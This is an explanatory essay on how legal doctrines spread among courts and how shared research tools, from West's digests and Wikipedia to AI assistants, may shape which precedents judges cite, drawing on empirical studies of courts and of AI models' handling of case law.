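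For about twenty-five years the states seemed to be converging. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about 10% of cases by the mid-1990s, then rose again. Niblett and his co-authors note that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have reported that the law had settled. Nothing in the economics of construction explains the later rise in exceptions.

The late rise rests on few cases, since only 57 decisions in 35 years used an idiosyncratic exception. The upward trend after 1995 falls just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance (*t* = 1.83). It is somewhat firmer (*t* = 2.01) if the count includes the 61 cases in which a court accepted such an exception in principle but found that it didn't fit the facts. The researchers also chose the turning point after seeing the data, which makes a trend easier to find. It is safer to conclude that agreement stopped growing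 and probably declined. Either way, courts had not settled on one national rule after 35 years.

The disagreement looks different in the states that heard the most cases:

| State | Decisions | Any exception | Idiosyncratic exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 34 | 52.9% | 8.8% |
| Florida | 47 | 40.4% | 6.4% |
| Ohio | 32 | 37.5% | 6.3% |
| Illinois | 56 | 32.1% | 7.1% |
| New York | 44 | 15.9% | 4.5% |
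| All other states | 248 | 39.1% | 17.3% |

The five busiest states differed widely in how often they made any exception, but all five rarely used exceptions that other courts rejected. Such exceptions were more than twice as common in other states. Within states that heard more than ten cases, the first ten decisions were also more likely to use them than later decisions. Courts with little case law of their own seem to have experimented more. But courts with more experience still experimented, and about three-quarters of the rejected exceptions after 1997 came from states with ten or more cases.

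Niblett and colleagues tested several other explanations and found no effect from how a state chooses its judges, the judges' ideology, the region or the state's economic growth. Lawyers adapted as the rule took hold, pleading carelessness less often and misrepresentation more often. That helps explain the accepted exceptions, such as fraud, but not the idiosyncratic ones, because their late rise came from courts adopting old arguments that other courts had already rejected. Niblett and colleagues also found mild evidence that courts sympathized with the weaker side. Courts used an idiosyncratic exception in 17.6% of cases where a weak plaintiff sued a strong defendant, against 7.4% where both sides were strong. But the rate was also 17.6% when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, though that group had only 34 cases, so sympathy can't fully explain the pattern.

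A prominent decision didn't unite the courts either. In 1986 the US Supreme Court strongly endorsed the economic loss rule in *East River*, a case about ship turbines, but state courts applying state law could find it persuasive without having to follow it. Among later state decisions, those that cited *East River* denied the plaintiff recovery 76% of the time, compared with 63% for those that didn't. Judges who had already made up their minds may have cited it for its prestige, and courts cited it less and less after the early 1990s.

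In *The Economic Loss Rule*, Farnsworth calls the rule's rise the most important and most confusing recent development in American tort law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the common law, has since tried to clarify the rule.

### Why courts borrow from one another

Despite such disagreements, state supreme courts often cite decisions that don't bind them. A court that faces a new question can save work by starting from another court's answer. Oregon State University's *Actors in the Judicial Process*, a textbook, notes that two factors have predicted these citations since the first study in 1936. Courts cite courts that are nearby and courts that have a reputation for good opinions. Hinkle and Nelson (2016), in *The Transmission of Legal Precedent among State Supreme Courts*, found that both still mattered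 after research had moved online. Their data covered every citation in every decision by the 52 state supreme courts in 2010. (Texas and Oklahoma have two each.)

It matters whether judges adopt another court's rule because they find it convincing, which political scientists call learning, or because others have adopted it, which they call emulation. *Learning from and Emulating Their Peers* (Matthews, 2024) quotes an interview with one judge as an example of emulation. He would probably follow seven other appeals courts if his own court hadn't ruled, but he added that they would need "a pretty logical argument", so even this example is partly learning.

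Matthews tried to distinguish emulation from learning by examining the pattern of citations among state supreme courts from 1960 to 2010, in cases on family law and the rules for judges' conduct. She reasoned that emulation would concentrate citations on a few popular courts, while learning would lead courts to follow references from one opinion to the next. For example, if Tennessee's court cites a Texas decision that relies on a California one, learning should make it more likely to cite California too.

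In judicial conduct cases, courts followed references in this way. In family law they were less likely to do so than the rest of the model would predict, and popular courts didn't attract extra citations. Matthews concludes that courts learn rather than emulate, but that this depends on the subject. The evidence for learning is one pattern in one field, and copying could produce the same pattern. A clerk in Tennessee who takes the California reference from the Texas opinion without reading the case leaves the same citation as a judge who studies it. Either way, one court's research becomes the next court's starting point, and a shared source would work the same way on a larger scale.

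A few decisions also receive a large share of the citations between countries. Hoadley, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *A Global Community of Courts*, examined 1.56 million judgments from the senior courts of 26 common-law countries. Just 611 cases received a quarter of all cross-border citations. The most cited, with 1,477, was *American Cyanamid v Ethicon*, an English decision on temporary court orders. A common explanation is that each citation makes a case easier to find and so more likely to be cited again. Editors may also contribute. Of the 100 British cases that foreign courts cited most, 86 had appeared in *The Law Reports*, whose editors select decisions likely to have lasting importance. The editors may have judged importance well, or their selection may have made the cases famous.

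As case law went online, foreign citations grew from about 70,000 links in 1990 to 384,336 in 2020, and the cited cases became on average less central to the citation network. Hoadley and colleagues found a similar decline when they distributed the citations at random, so the growth of the network may explain it, rather than judges using better access to look beyond landmark cases.

### What a shared assistant could do to a new rule

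Almost all of this evidence comes from courts without AI, so applying it to AI requires inference. If early adoption by many courts does help a doctrine survive, an assistant that most courts use could speed up that adoption. It could show a new Oregon ruling to judges in Florida and Maine within weeks, with no need for proximity, prestige or a chain of references. An assistant that ranks cases by how often courts have cited them would instead hold new rulings back, because they start with no citations. By the time one ranked near the top of the results, the few years in which most opinions get their first citation might have passed.

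A hypothetical example shows how much could depend on the assistant. Suppose twelve courts that don't bind one another consider a new ruling, and each independently has a 30% chance of adopting it. There is about a 28% chance that at least five adopt it, and about a 75% chance that between three and nine do, which would leave the courts plainly divided.

Now suppose all twelve consult the same assistant, which has a one-in-three chance of recommending the ruling. If it does, each court adopts the ruling with probability 80%, and if it doesn't, with probability 5%. Each court's overall chance is still 30%, and the chance that at least five adopt the ruling barely changes, at 33%. But the chance of a plain division drops to about 16%. Most of the time, ten or more courts adopt the ruling or no more than two do. The assistant makes courts more likely to adopt or reject a new rule together, without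 making the rule less likely to succeed. It also cuts short percolation, the stage at which several courts work out a question separately before a higher court settles it.

Real courts would not rule this uniformly. The losing side's lawyer has good reason to look for rulings that the assistant left out, and in the economic loss cases, courts revived arguments that others had rejected long before. The courts that experimented most in those cases had the fewest precedents of their own, and they would probably benefit most from an assistant that supplies other states' answers.

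Early spread might also stop predicting whether a doctrine lasts. Historically, a rule that many courts adopted had usually persuaded many judges, or at least their clerks, one court at a time. If the same courts adopted a rule because one AI system recommended it, the rule would have as many citations without having persuaded each court separately, and judges might drop it as soon as the recommendation changed.

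## Can a shared research source change what judges cite?

A research tool can spread a doctrine among courts only if what judges read affects what they cite. Citation counts alone can't show this, because cases get encyclopedia articles and rank high in search results partly because judges already cite them. Separating cause from effect requires choosing at random which cases to publicize, as researchers from MIT, Cornell and Maynooth University in Ireland did with Wikipedia.

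### The Irish Wikipedia experiment

In *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (2024), Thompson, Luo and colleagues chose Ireland because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases, whereas many US Supreme Court decisions already had articles. Law students and teachers at Maynooth wrote articles on 154 decisions of the Irish Supreme Court, which bind the courts below it. The team published 77 of the articles and kept the other 77 offline.

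The researchers used software to pair decisions from the same year and area of law that had similar press coverage and similar numbers of supporting, neutral and negative citations. The two decisions in a pair dealt with different topics, but judges had been citing them about equally often. The researchers then picked one decision from each pair at random and published the article about it.

The researchers then made a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares how two groups change over time:

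effect = (published after − published before) − (unpublished after − unpublished before)

Suppose the published cases rise from 0.50 to 0.55 citations a month, while the unpublished ones fall from 0.50 to 0.43. The effect is 0.05 − (−0.07) = 0.12 citations a month. Subtracting the change in the unpublished cases removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a court holiday.

The estimated increase was 0.12 citations a month, or 23% of the previous year's average of 0.52. If the Wikipedia articles had no effect, chance would still produce a difference that large in about 7% of random draws, or 12% in a simpler estimate that ignores the pairs. MIT News' *Study finds Wikipedia influences judicial behavior* calls the increase statistically significant, but both probabilities are above the usual 5% threshold.

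The result is much clearer for the High Court, which hears the more serious Irish cases first, than for the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court, which review decisions from below. High Court citations to the published cases rose by 0.129 per case per month from a base of 0.193, an increase of 66%, or about ten extra citations a month across all 77 cases. Chance would produce such a result less than once in a thousand draws. The estimates for the two higher courts were close to zero. The High Court result stayed significant whichever pair the researchers left out, so no single popular case produced it. A statistical model designed for counts put the increase closer to a doubling, which suggests that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

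Citations fell generally in 2020, which Thompson and colleagues attribute to the pandemic and the court calendar. Part of the effect was that cases with published articles mostly avoided this decline. In the within-pair estimate, they lost almost no High Court citations, while cases without published articles lost about 0.13 a month. The articles may have kept cases in use more than they drew new attention to them. Sixty-six of the 77 articles went online in May 2020 and the count ended that December, so the experiment can't show whether early extra citations lead to more citations years later.

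### Why only the High Court?

Thompson and colleagues think the explanation is workload. High Court judges must hear witnesses and establish the facts before they apply the law. Between January 2019 and January 2021, the High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts. The High Court's president said on retiring that it needed 17 or 18 more judges, an increase of about 40%. A web search for a case often shows a Wikipedia summary beside the results, and the summary is faster to read than a judgment.

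The workload explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomized the articles, not the workload. The High Court also differs from the other courts in its role and the kinds of cases it hears, and either difference could matter. If the workload explanation is right, AI research tools should have the most influence in busy trial courts. Those courts' decisions usually bind few or no other courts, so a shared source would most influence the decisions that carry the least authority.

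### What the judges took from the articles

The team also tested whether judges borrowed the articles' wording. Software measured word frequencies in each text, gave less weight to common words, and scored how closely judgments matched the articles on the cases they cited. The students had written articles on all 154 cases, so the researchers could score the unpublished articles too. After publication, the judgments' similarity to the published articles rose more than their similarity to the unpublished ones. The pattern remained when the researchers removed direct quotations from the articles, so it didn't come only from judges and students quoting the same passages.

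This suggests that judges used Wikipedia for more than finding the original decision. The evidence is weaker than for High Court citations, though. Chance alone would produce increases this large between 3.5% and 13.7% of the time, depending on the version of the test, and the similarity score has no natural unit, so it doesn't show how much wording judges took.

The extra citations could have come from judges and their staff or from lawyers, whose filings Thompson and colleagues couldn't obtain. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers used a legal database that classifies each citation as positive if it supports the judge's conclusion, negative if it distinguishes the earlier case, or neutral if it describes the legal background. They reasoned that if only lawyers used Wikipedia, lawyers on both sides would use it, and judges would cite cases with Wikipedia articles more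 often both positively and negatively. Positive High Court citations rose by 85%, while negative ones barely changed. The researchers take this as a sign that judges or their assistants were looking for support while writing decisions.

That inference is shaky because negative citations are rare. The cases in the sample had on average 3.0 positive citations and 0.42 negative ones, so an equal percentage rise in both would add about seven times as many positive citations as negative ones. Positive citations rose by 0.017 a month, so an equal percentage rise would add only about 0.002 negative ones, and the estimate was 0.001. The evidence for a difference between the two effects was also weak (*p* = 0.083). The researchers acknowledge that lawyers could have used Wikipedia while judges drew more on the winning side's filings.

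More than four-fifths of the extra High Court citations were neutral, so the articles mainly changed which cases judges mentioned as background. The rise in positive citations shows some effect on the cases they relied on. The experiment didn't measure whether the articles changed who won or lost.

The researchers chose at random which cases would have Wikipedia articles published about them, so those cases gained citations because they were easier to find, regardless of their merits. Volunteers who write about law usually choose famous cases, so Wikipedia would ordinarily further entrench cases that are already influential. But a source that featured neglected decisions could presumably help those instead.

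### Printed digests and rival databases

American lawyers shared research tools long before Wikipedia. In the 1890s the publisher West began sorting points of law from court decisions under numbered headings, called Key Numbers, in printed volumes known as digests. A lawyer researching the marina clause had to decide whether to look under contracts, shipping or negligence, and would then find the cases West's editors had put there.

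Mart (2017) says in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* that West's digest system built a nineteenth-century view of law into research. It divided contract law, for example, into categories such as formation, performance and breach. Researchers in developing fields such as civil rights sometimes found that the headings hindered them more than they helped. Scholars dispute how much the digests shaped legal thought. Mart cites Robert Berring's account of West's dominance and a reply by Joseph Custer that appeals to empirical research. She also notes that many lawyers didn't use West's products, and that law schools taught similar categories anyway. The headings weren't randomly assigned to researchers, so their effect is hard to separate from that of legal education. Shared headings also didn't produce agreement on rules. State courts, for example, remained divided over the economic loss rule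 for decades while West's digests were a standard tool.

After online databases introduced full-text search, Mart, who directed the law library at the University of Colorado, tested whether different companies' software finds the same cases. She ran the same 50 searches in six databases: Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. She limited each search to the reported decisions of one federal jurisdiction, so the databases were searching nearly identical collections. Her assistants compared the top ten results from each search, 3,000 in all.

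Among the top ten results from six legal databases, on average 40% of the cases appeared in only one database and 25% in just two. Only about 7% appeared in all six. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Mysterious search algorithms* (2023) reports that between Lexis and Westlaw alone, 72% of the cases were unique to one of them. Research assistants judged 67% of Westlaw's top ten and 57% of Lexis's relevant, compared with roughly 40 to 45% for the other four. Poor results don't explain all of the differences, because every database found relevant cases that the others missed.

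The results also changed over time. In 2013 Mart searched four of the databases for "right to receive information", a concept in constitutional law, and repeated the search in 2016. Seven of Lexis's ten results were new, although all seven cases had existed in 2013. Google Scholar returned the same ten cases in a different order. It also returned the highest share of older cases in the main study, and Mart cites research concluding that its ranking gives the most weight to citation counts. Ranking cases this way could entrench precedent without anyone intending it.

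These were simple keyword searches, and a careful lawyer would refine them and look past the first ten results. Two lawyers who start from different lists may still reach the same leading case, because the opinions on both lists cite it. The assistants also agreed only moderately about relevance. Still, the study suggests that research software need not pull a whole profession towards the same cases. If judges cite what they find first, as the Irish experiment suggests, using several databases could preserve some variety even if each one leads its own users to cite more similar cases.

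### China's compulsory search for similar cases

Chinese courts mainly apply statutes, and earlier decisions generally don't bind them. But in July 2020 the Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar cases in some situations, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020). Judges must search when someone proposes sending the case to the court's specialized judges' meeting or its adjudication committee, a senior body that discusses difficult cases. They must also search when the governing principles are unclear or courts haven't agreed on them, when a court president or division head orders it, and in other relevant circumstances. A case counts as similar if its basic facts, main points of dispute or questions of law resemble those of the pending case.

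The judge works through four categories in order:

1. Guiding Cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects and publishes.
2. The Supreme People's Court's model cases and its own judgments.
3. Reference cases and judgments from the province's high court.
4. Judgments of the next higher court and of the judge's own court.

A judge who finds a match in one category can stop searching. Judges should follow a matching Guiding Case unless it conflicts with newer law, and may consider matching cases from the other categories. If a party cites a Guiding Case, the court must state in its judgment whether it followed the case and why.

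The order of the categories directs judges to the highest authorities first, which could entrench those authorities. But outside the Guiding Cases, judges must prefer decisions from the previous three years, which discourages reliance on old cases. A tool that always searches for the newest decision from the most senior court could make judges' citations very uniform while keeping them recent.

*Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2020) says the guidance is meant to make decisions more consistent and that much of it codifies what courts already did. Judges also had another reason to conform. The Diplomat (2019) reported that, under earlier reforms, a judgment that conflicted with similar ones from the same court or a higher one was supposed to trigger supervision by the court's president.

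Chinese judges have rarely cited Guiding Cases. *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System*, Xu's study of more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021, reports that about one Chinese judgment in 13,000 cited a Guiding Case in 2020, and that more than half of China's courts had never cited one by the end of 2022. Xu notes that judges rely on Guiding Cases without citation many times more often than they cite them. He also found that judgments mentioning a similar-case search almost never name the cases it turned up. Judges record that analysis in an internal file that the parties can't see, so outsiders can't easily check whether the searches lead judges to the same authorities.

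Evidence on whether decisions have become more consistent is thin. *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?* (Chen, 2024) used software to compare the text of 523 Chinese judgments. The more similar two cases were, the more similar the judges' reasoning. But neither similar facts nor similar reasoning was significantly correlated with differences in the sentences judges imposed. This resembles the marina example, where judges gave the same reasons but reached different results. The study doesn't compare judgments from before and after the 2020 rule, so it can't show what effect the searches had. Judges may also use stock phrases in similar cases, which would make their reasoning look more alike than it is.

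*Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence that search results can affect outcomes. In this experiment, 94 criminal-law students, most of whom had passed China's national judicial exam, were asked to sentence defendants in four real cases: an injury, a robbery, a rape and a murder. For each one, the students received a list of six earlier cases, which was randomly assigned to be balanced, tilted towards light sentences or tilted towards harsh ones.

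Students who saw the harsh list gave significantly harsher sentences, while the light list had no significant effect. But in the injury case, the harsh list also led some students to choose supervision or detention, which are lighter than prison. In interviews, some of them said the defendant's conduct looked minor beside the cases they had read. A shared list can therefore push readers away from its examples as well as towards them. The students did the exercise online, heard no lawyers and faced no appeal, so the effect on judges could be smaller.

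Overworked judges may also go outside the official system to convenient sources that can spread mistakes as easily as sound precedents. Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* describes Chinese courts citing a "phantom opinion", which some lower-court judges may have picked up through search engines such as Baidu.

The Supreme People's Court has since narrowed the official source. According to China IP Law Update, the court held a press conference in February 2024 on a new People's Court Database, which judges must search. Xu reports that by November 2024 the database contained the Guiding Cases and about 4,000 other selected decisions. China Judgments Online, the general database, has more than 100 million judgments. Judges who search the smaller database are more likely to find the same cases.

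### From an encyclopedia article to an AI assistant

The Irish experiment shows that a convenient source can change citations even in a profession with strict rules about authority. An AI assistant could have a larger or smaller effect. The Irish study measured how one public text affected published judgments, which is different from what a later trial of AI assistance with judges in Pakistan measured.

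Everyone who opened one of the Irish articles read the same text. Lawyers who use AI choose among several products, and those built on different search software may offer different cases. That variety depends on the number of independent suppliers, which acquisitions can reduce. LexisNexis bought Ravel in June 2017, shortly before Mart's article appeared.

The Irish articles also hardly changed, apart from minor copyediting, whereas an assistant writes a new answer to each request. Two judges who word a question differently may therefore receive different cases, which would weaken convergence. But an assistant can also suggest cases that neither side cited, before the judge has formed a view. In MIT News's illustration of the Wikipedia effect, the judge already has a preliminary view, looks up cases from one side's brief, and paraphrases the summaries. An assistant's answers are also harder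 to check, because a judge's private exchange with it leaves no public copy. Anyone could read and correct the Wikipedia articles, and the researchers could compare their wording with later judgments.

AI-written case summaries are the closest equivalent to the Wikipedia articles. Thompson and colleagues note that vLex, a commercial legal database, already produces summaries with language models. Busy judges might well use these as they used Wikipedia. But the Irish cases gained citations because they had a summary and comparable cases didn't. If software summarizes every decision, that advantage disappears, and the order in which the search engine lists the summaries matters instead.

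Ferrari and colleagues describe Brazilian courts that use AI to draft both summaries and judgments. At the Supreme Court, a tool called MARIA drafts the short summaries that accompany opinions, and the justices edit and approve them. In Rio de Janeiro's state courts, ASSIS drafts decisions from the case file and existing case law. One purpose of ChatJT, used in the labor courts, is to help judges write rulings that follow prevailing precedents. Brazil's rules require human review and forbid judges to ask AI how a case should come out. Even so, a judge who starts from a draft has far less left to decide than one who read the Irish articles. Those articles averaged fewer than a thousand words about a single case, and judges had to work out where that case belonged in the judgment.

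## Do AI models favour established precedent?

Judges' citations depend partly on which cases their sources show them, so it matters which cases AI models offer. The models are likely to lean towards settled law because famous cases appear more often in their training text, and search software may rank cases by how often courts have cited them. Models may also miss changes in the law made after their training ended.

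### Famous cases and training text

*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes tests in which models answered questions about US cases, such as whether a named case exists or whether two cases agree. The models made up answers less often about more prominent cases. They did poorly on local courts and best on cases several years behind current doctrine. The tests resemble those of Dahl and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that models made up answers to between 58% and 88% of legal questions. Developers have since replaced those models, so the overall error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

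These tests concern cases that the questioner has named, so they don't show which cases a model would suggest unprompted. They do suggest that AI could entrench precedent indirectly. If an assistant describes famous cases correctly and obscure ones badly, lawyers who check its work will keep the famous cases and discard many of the others.

A test of AI models on Indian contract law included questions where a newer statute departs from a large body of old decisions. Indian judges used to have discretion over whether to grant specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying for breaking it. A 2018 amendment made it the normal remedy, with exceptions. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three AI products 60 contract disputes adapted from real cases, with names and dates removed (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got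 all twenty questions on how contracts are formed right, but only seven of the ten on the amendment and related recent law. Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, got six of those ten right, and Meta AI got five.

The amendment was years old when developers trained these models, so a training cut-off can't explain the mistakes. John and colleagues propose "precedent overfitting", meaning that the many judgments from before 2018 outweigh the few later ones. They had no access to the models' internals, so this remains a hypothesis, and for GPT-5.2 it is based on three wrong answers.

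Other details weaken this evidence further. Four of GPT-5.2's 60 answers were wrong despite a confidence score of at least 9 out of 10. At most three of those could have concerned the amendment, so at least one was about older law. Some of the newer law was unsettled. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that the amendment didn't apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in 2024, but the researchers still required a definite verdict.

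### Search engines that count citations

An assistant that searches a case database depends less on what its model learned in training and more on how the search engine ranks cases. Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law*, tested the effect of including citations in the ranking. Their software used the facts of 3,231 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to search for the earlier cases that each judgment cited. Keyword matching put 62% of those cases among its top 1,000 results. Adding each case's citation count raised the figure to 71%. Ranking by citation count alone, ignoring the facts, found 39%.

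For US federal opinions, the best weight to give citation counts was zero. A developer would therefore have good reason to favor heavily cited cases in a tool for the European court, but not in one for US federal courts.

Researchers also score such tests in a way that favors established authority. They count a search as successful if it finds the cases that judges cited, and count a neglected decision as a miss even if it would have supported the judgment better. Developers who tune software on this score train it to reproduce judges' existing habits.

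The most successful system in the European test found 80% of the cited cases. It searched both the text of each case and the passages in which later judgments describe it. A decision from last month has no such passages, so the system can find it only through its own wording. Liu and colleagues used only passages written before the judgment in question. When they dropped that limit, about 15% of the method's apparent gain came from citations that might not yet have existed.

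*Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a research prototype for fair use, the rule that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission. The prototype ranks cases partly by PageRank, which gives a case a high score if other high-scoring cases cite it. The paper acknowledges that an important 2023 Supreme Court decision had little time to collect citations. Users set the ranking weights, so a lawyer looking for recent law could reduce the influence of citations.

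### When the law has changed

A model may apply an outdated rule if the ruling that changed it came after the model's training ended and no search supplies it. Models can also make the opposite mistake and apply a new rule to a case governed by the old one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests for both errors with 312 questions about German statutes. In some questions, the legislature had changed the law after the model's training. In others, the facts dated from before a change, so the old version applied and the error would be to prefer the newer text. The paper concludes that a reliable system must treat the date of the law as a strict requirement. A bias towards recent law would work against entrenchment, but it would still be a mistake.

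Models don't always use a new ruling correctly, even when they are given its text. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 instances in which the US Supreme Court expressly overruled one or more of its own decisions. They gave each model the full text of the overruling opinion and asked which cases the opinion overruled. GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave a complete and correct answer 71% of the time. When they named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, it was right 75% of the time and wrongly answered "false" in 55 instances.

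GPT-5 did much worse on old opinions. It identified the overruled cases in 82% of the opinions from 1954 onwards, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of the 17 earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro varied less, from 65% to 75%. A model that misses an overruling will treat the overruled case as good law. But legal databases mark overruled cases, so an assistant with access to those marks doesn't have to identify them from the opinions. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025.

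Judges can also limit a precedent by distinguishing it. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2026), Zhang, Gray and colleagues tested whether models can tell which differences between two cases justify a different result. They reduced each case to four facts and gave the models a chart showing how the facts bear on the legal issues. The models, which included GPT-5, could list the differences accurately but identified exactly the right set of significant ones in only 11% to 34% of tests.

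An answer counted as wrong if it omitted one item or included one extra. This standard is harsh, and it doesn't show which kind of error a model tends to make. A model that overlooks significant differences will apply old cases too widely, while a model that finds too many will set old cases aside too easily.

### A war crimes appeal, decided by judges, students and GPT-4o

The best-known evidence that models adhere to precedent comes from two studies by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran. Both studies tested AI models with experiments that other researchers had run on American federal judges.

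*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 judges to decide an appeal. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia by supporting the army that committed them. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his support towards the crimes. The file contained the trial judgment, an agreed statement of facts, both sides' briefs, the statute and one earlier appeal decision.

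Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant in a 2×2 design. Half of the judges received a precedent holding that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported upholding the conviction. The other half received one holding that it was necessary, which supported reversing it. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a man who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. In a later study, Spamann and Klöhn gave the same case to 91 law students.

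Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and effects in their paper.

| Precedent in the file | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Supports upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Supports reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
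| Supports reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant 93% of the time and that of the sympathetic one 56% of the time. The precedent had no significant effect on them, and they upheld more convictions when it didn't support doing so. GPT-4o responded to the precedent, upholding 98% of convictions when the precedent supported that and 76% when it didn't, but the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. The students behaved much like GPT-4o.

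GPT-4o did not consistently follow precedent, since it upheld three-quarters of the convictions that precedent suggested reversing. Posner and Saran suspect that the model reflects a pattern in its training text, because appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review. That would mean it tends to favour the decision under review regardless of precedent, a tendency that was weaker among the students.

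Several features of the experiment limit the comparison. Only about eight judges decided each version of the case. The precedent was persuasive, not binding. GPT-4o couldn't take in the whole file, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. 100 runs of one model are more like one judge answering 100 times than like 100 judges.

The reasons given also differed. Precedent appeared in 99% of GPT-4o's explanations, compared with 61% of the judges' and 63% of the students'. Policy appeared in none of GPT-4o's explanations but in 63% of the students'. No explanation mentioned sympathy, even though it seems to have influenced the judges.

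Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, mostly without success. When they told it to take sympathy into account, its response mentioned the defendant's good conduct but treated it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, a judge who weighs moral and practical consequences, it used those consequences to justify the same result. The defendant's character did affect its response when they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a scholar. But according to the paper, the effect was the opposite of the one seen in the judges, and GPT-4o gave more support for convicting the sympathetic defendant.

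Posner and Saran first posted the study in January 2025 and later repeated it on newer models. Of 14 reruns with different models and settings, 12 produced decisions closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions used GPT-4.1. Some models that could read the full file responded to sympathy, though usually less than to precedent.

### A car accident and two states' laws

American judges rarely hear war crimes appeals. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026, accepted by a journal in October 2026) uses a more ordinary dispute, taken from an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann ran on 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

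The experiment varied three things, which makes a 2×2×2 design with eight versions:

- The case was in a court in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, a more open-ended test, under which judges apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people lived.
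- The accident happened in Kansas while both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- The details of their lives made either the injured woman or the driver more sympathetic.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the original materials, including the full text of every cited authority, and ran it 25 times on each version. In all 200 runs, it reached the result that Klerman and Spamann considered correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

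The 52% combines Wyoming, where 10 of 13 judges applied the rule correctly, with South Dakota, where only 22 of 48 chose the "correct" state. Posner and Saran doubt that all 26 of the others were wrong, because South Dakota's standard lists several connections to consider, including the place of the injury, and the authorities in the file permit exceptions. A judge who thought the links to the place of the accident were stronger may have used discretion the law allows. If every South Dakota decision counts as lawful, only three of the 61 judges departed from the law.

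About half of the South Dakota departures rest on a mistake. According to the study's review of the judges' explanations, 14 of the 26 said or implied that the two people lived in different states, because they looked at where the driver had moved after the accident. The test concerns where people lived when it happened. The other departures may be legitimate disagreement. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

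Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92%, GPT-4o at 90%, o4-mini at 79% and Llama 4 Maverick at 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. GPT-4.1 did so because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Most American states have abandoned Wyoming's rule, so GPT-4.1 may have applied the prevailing national approach instead of the binding local one. Training text could produce this kind of lean towards dominant authority, but the strongest models did not show it.

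### Following a file and choosing from a library

Both experiments gave the model a file that already contained the relevant authorities. They therefore test whether a model applies the law it receives, not whether it prefers older authority when it is free to search. In the war crimes case, the real tribunal changed its position on the main question between 2013 and 2014, but the file had only one precedent on that question, so the model never had to choose between an older decision and a newer one.

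The car accident case shows how much the materials given to a model can determine its answer. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's damages cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment but years before GPT-5 existed. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the case materials and asked whether Kansas had a cap, it answered yes every time, consistent with the materials. That was the right answer for the experiment, but a lawyer with an outdated file would want to know about the 2019 decision.

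No binding decision settles the marina dispute, so a model could follow the law and still use the shipping case, the gym case or the parking-ticket case. Training text and search rankings would have the most influence on that choice, and neither experiment covers this kind of dispute.

Outside the courts, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of past decisions from that of written rules. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, they asked models to decide refund, warranty and claim requests under written policies. They chose close calls, such as a request for an Airbnb refund because a rental's hot water ran out after ten minutes. Each request came with three near-identical past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from denial to approval raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Telling the model not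 to rely on past decisions reduced the effect to 29 points.

The effect also appeared in Claude Haiku 5.5 (28 points), GPT-6 Luna (23) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (11), but not in the most capable models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The smaller, cheaper models would therefore repeat earlier decisions even when those were wrong, while the larger ones followed the written policy. Courts can't simply put written policy ahead of past decisions in the same way, because in a common-law system the past decisions are often the rules.

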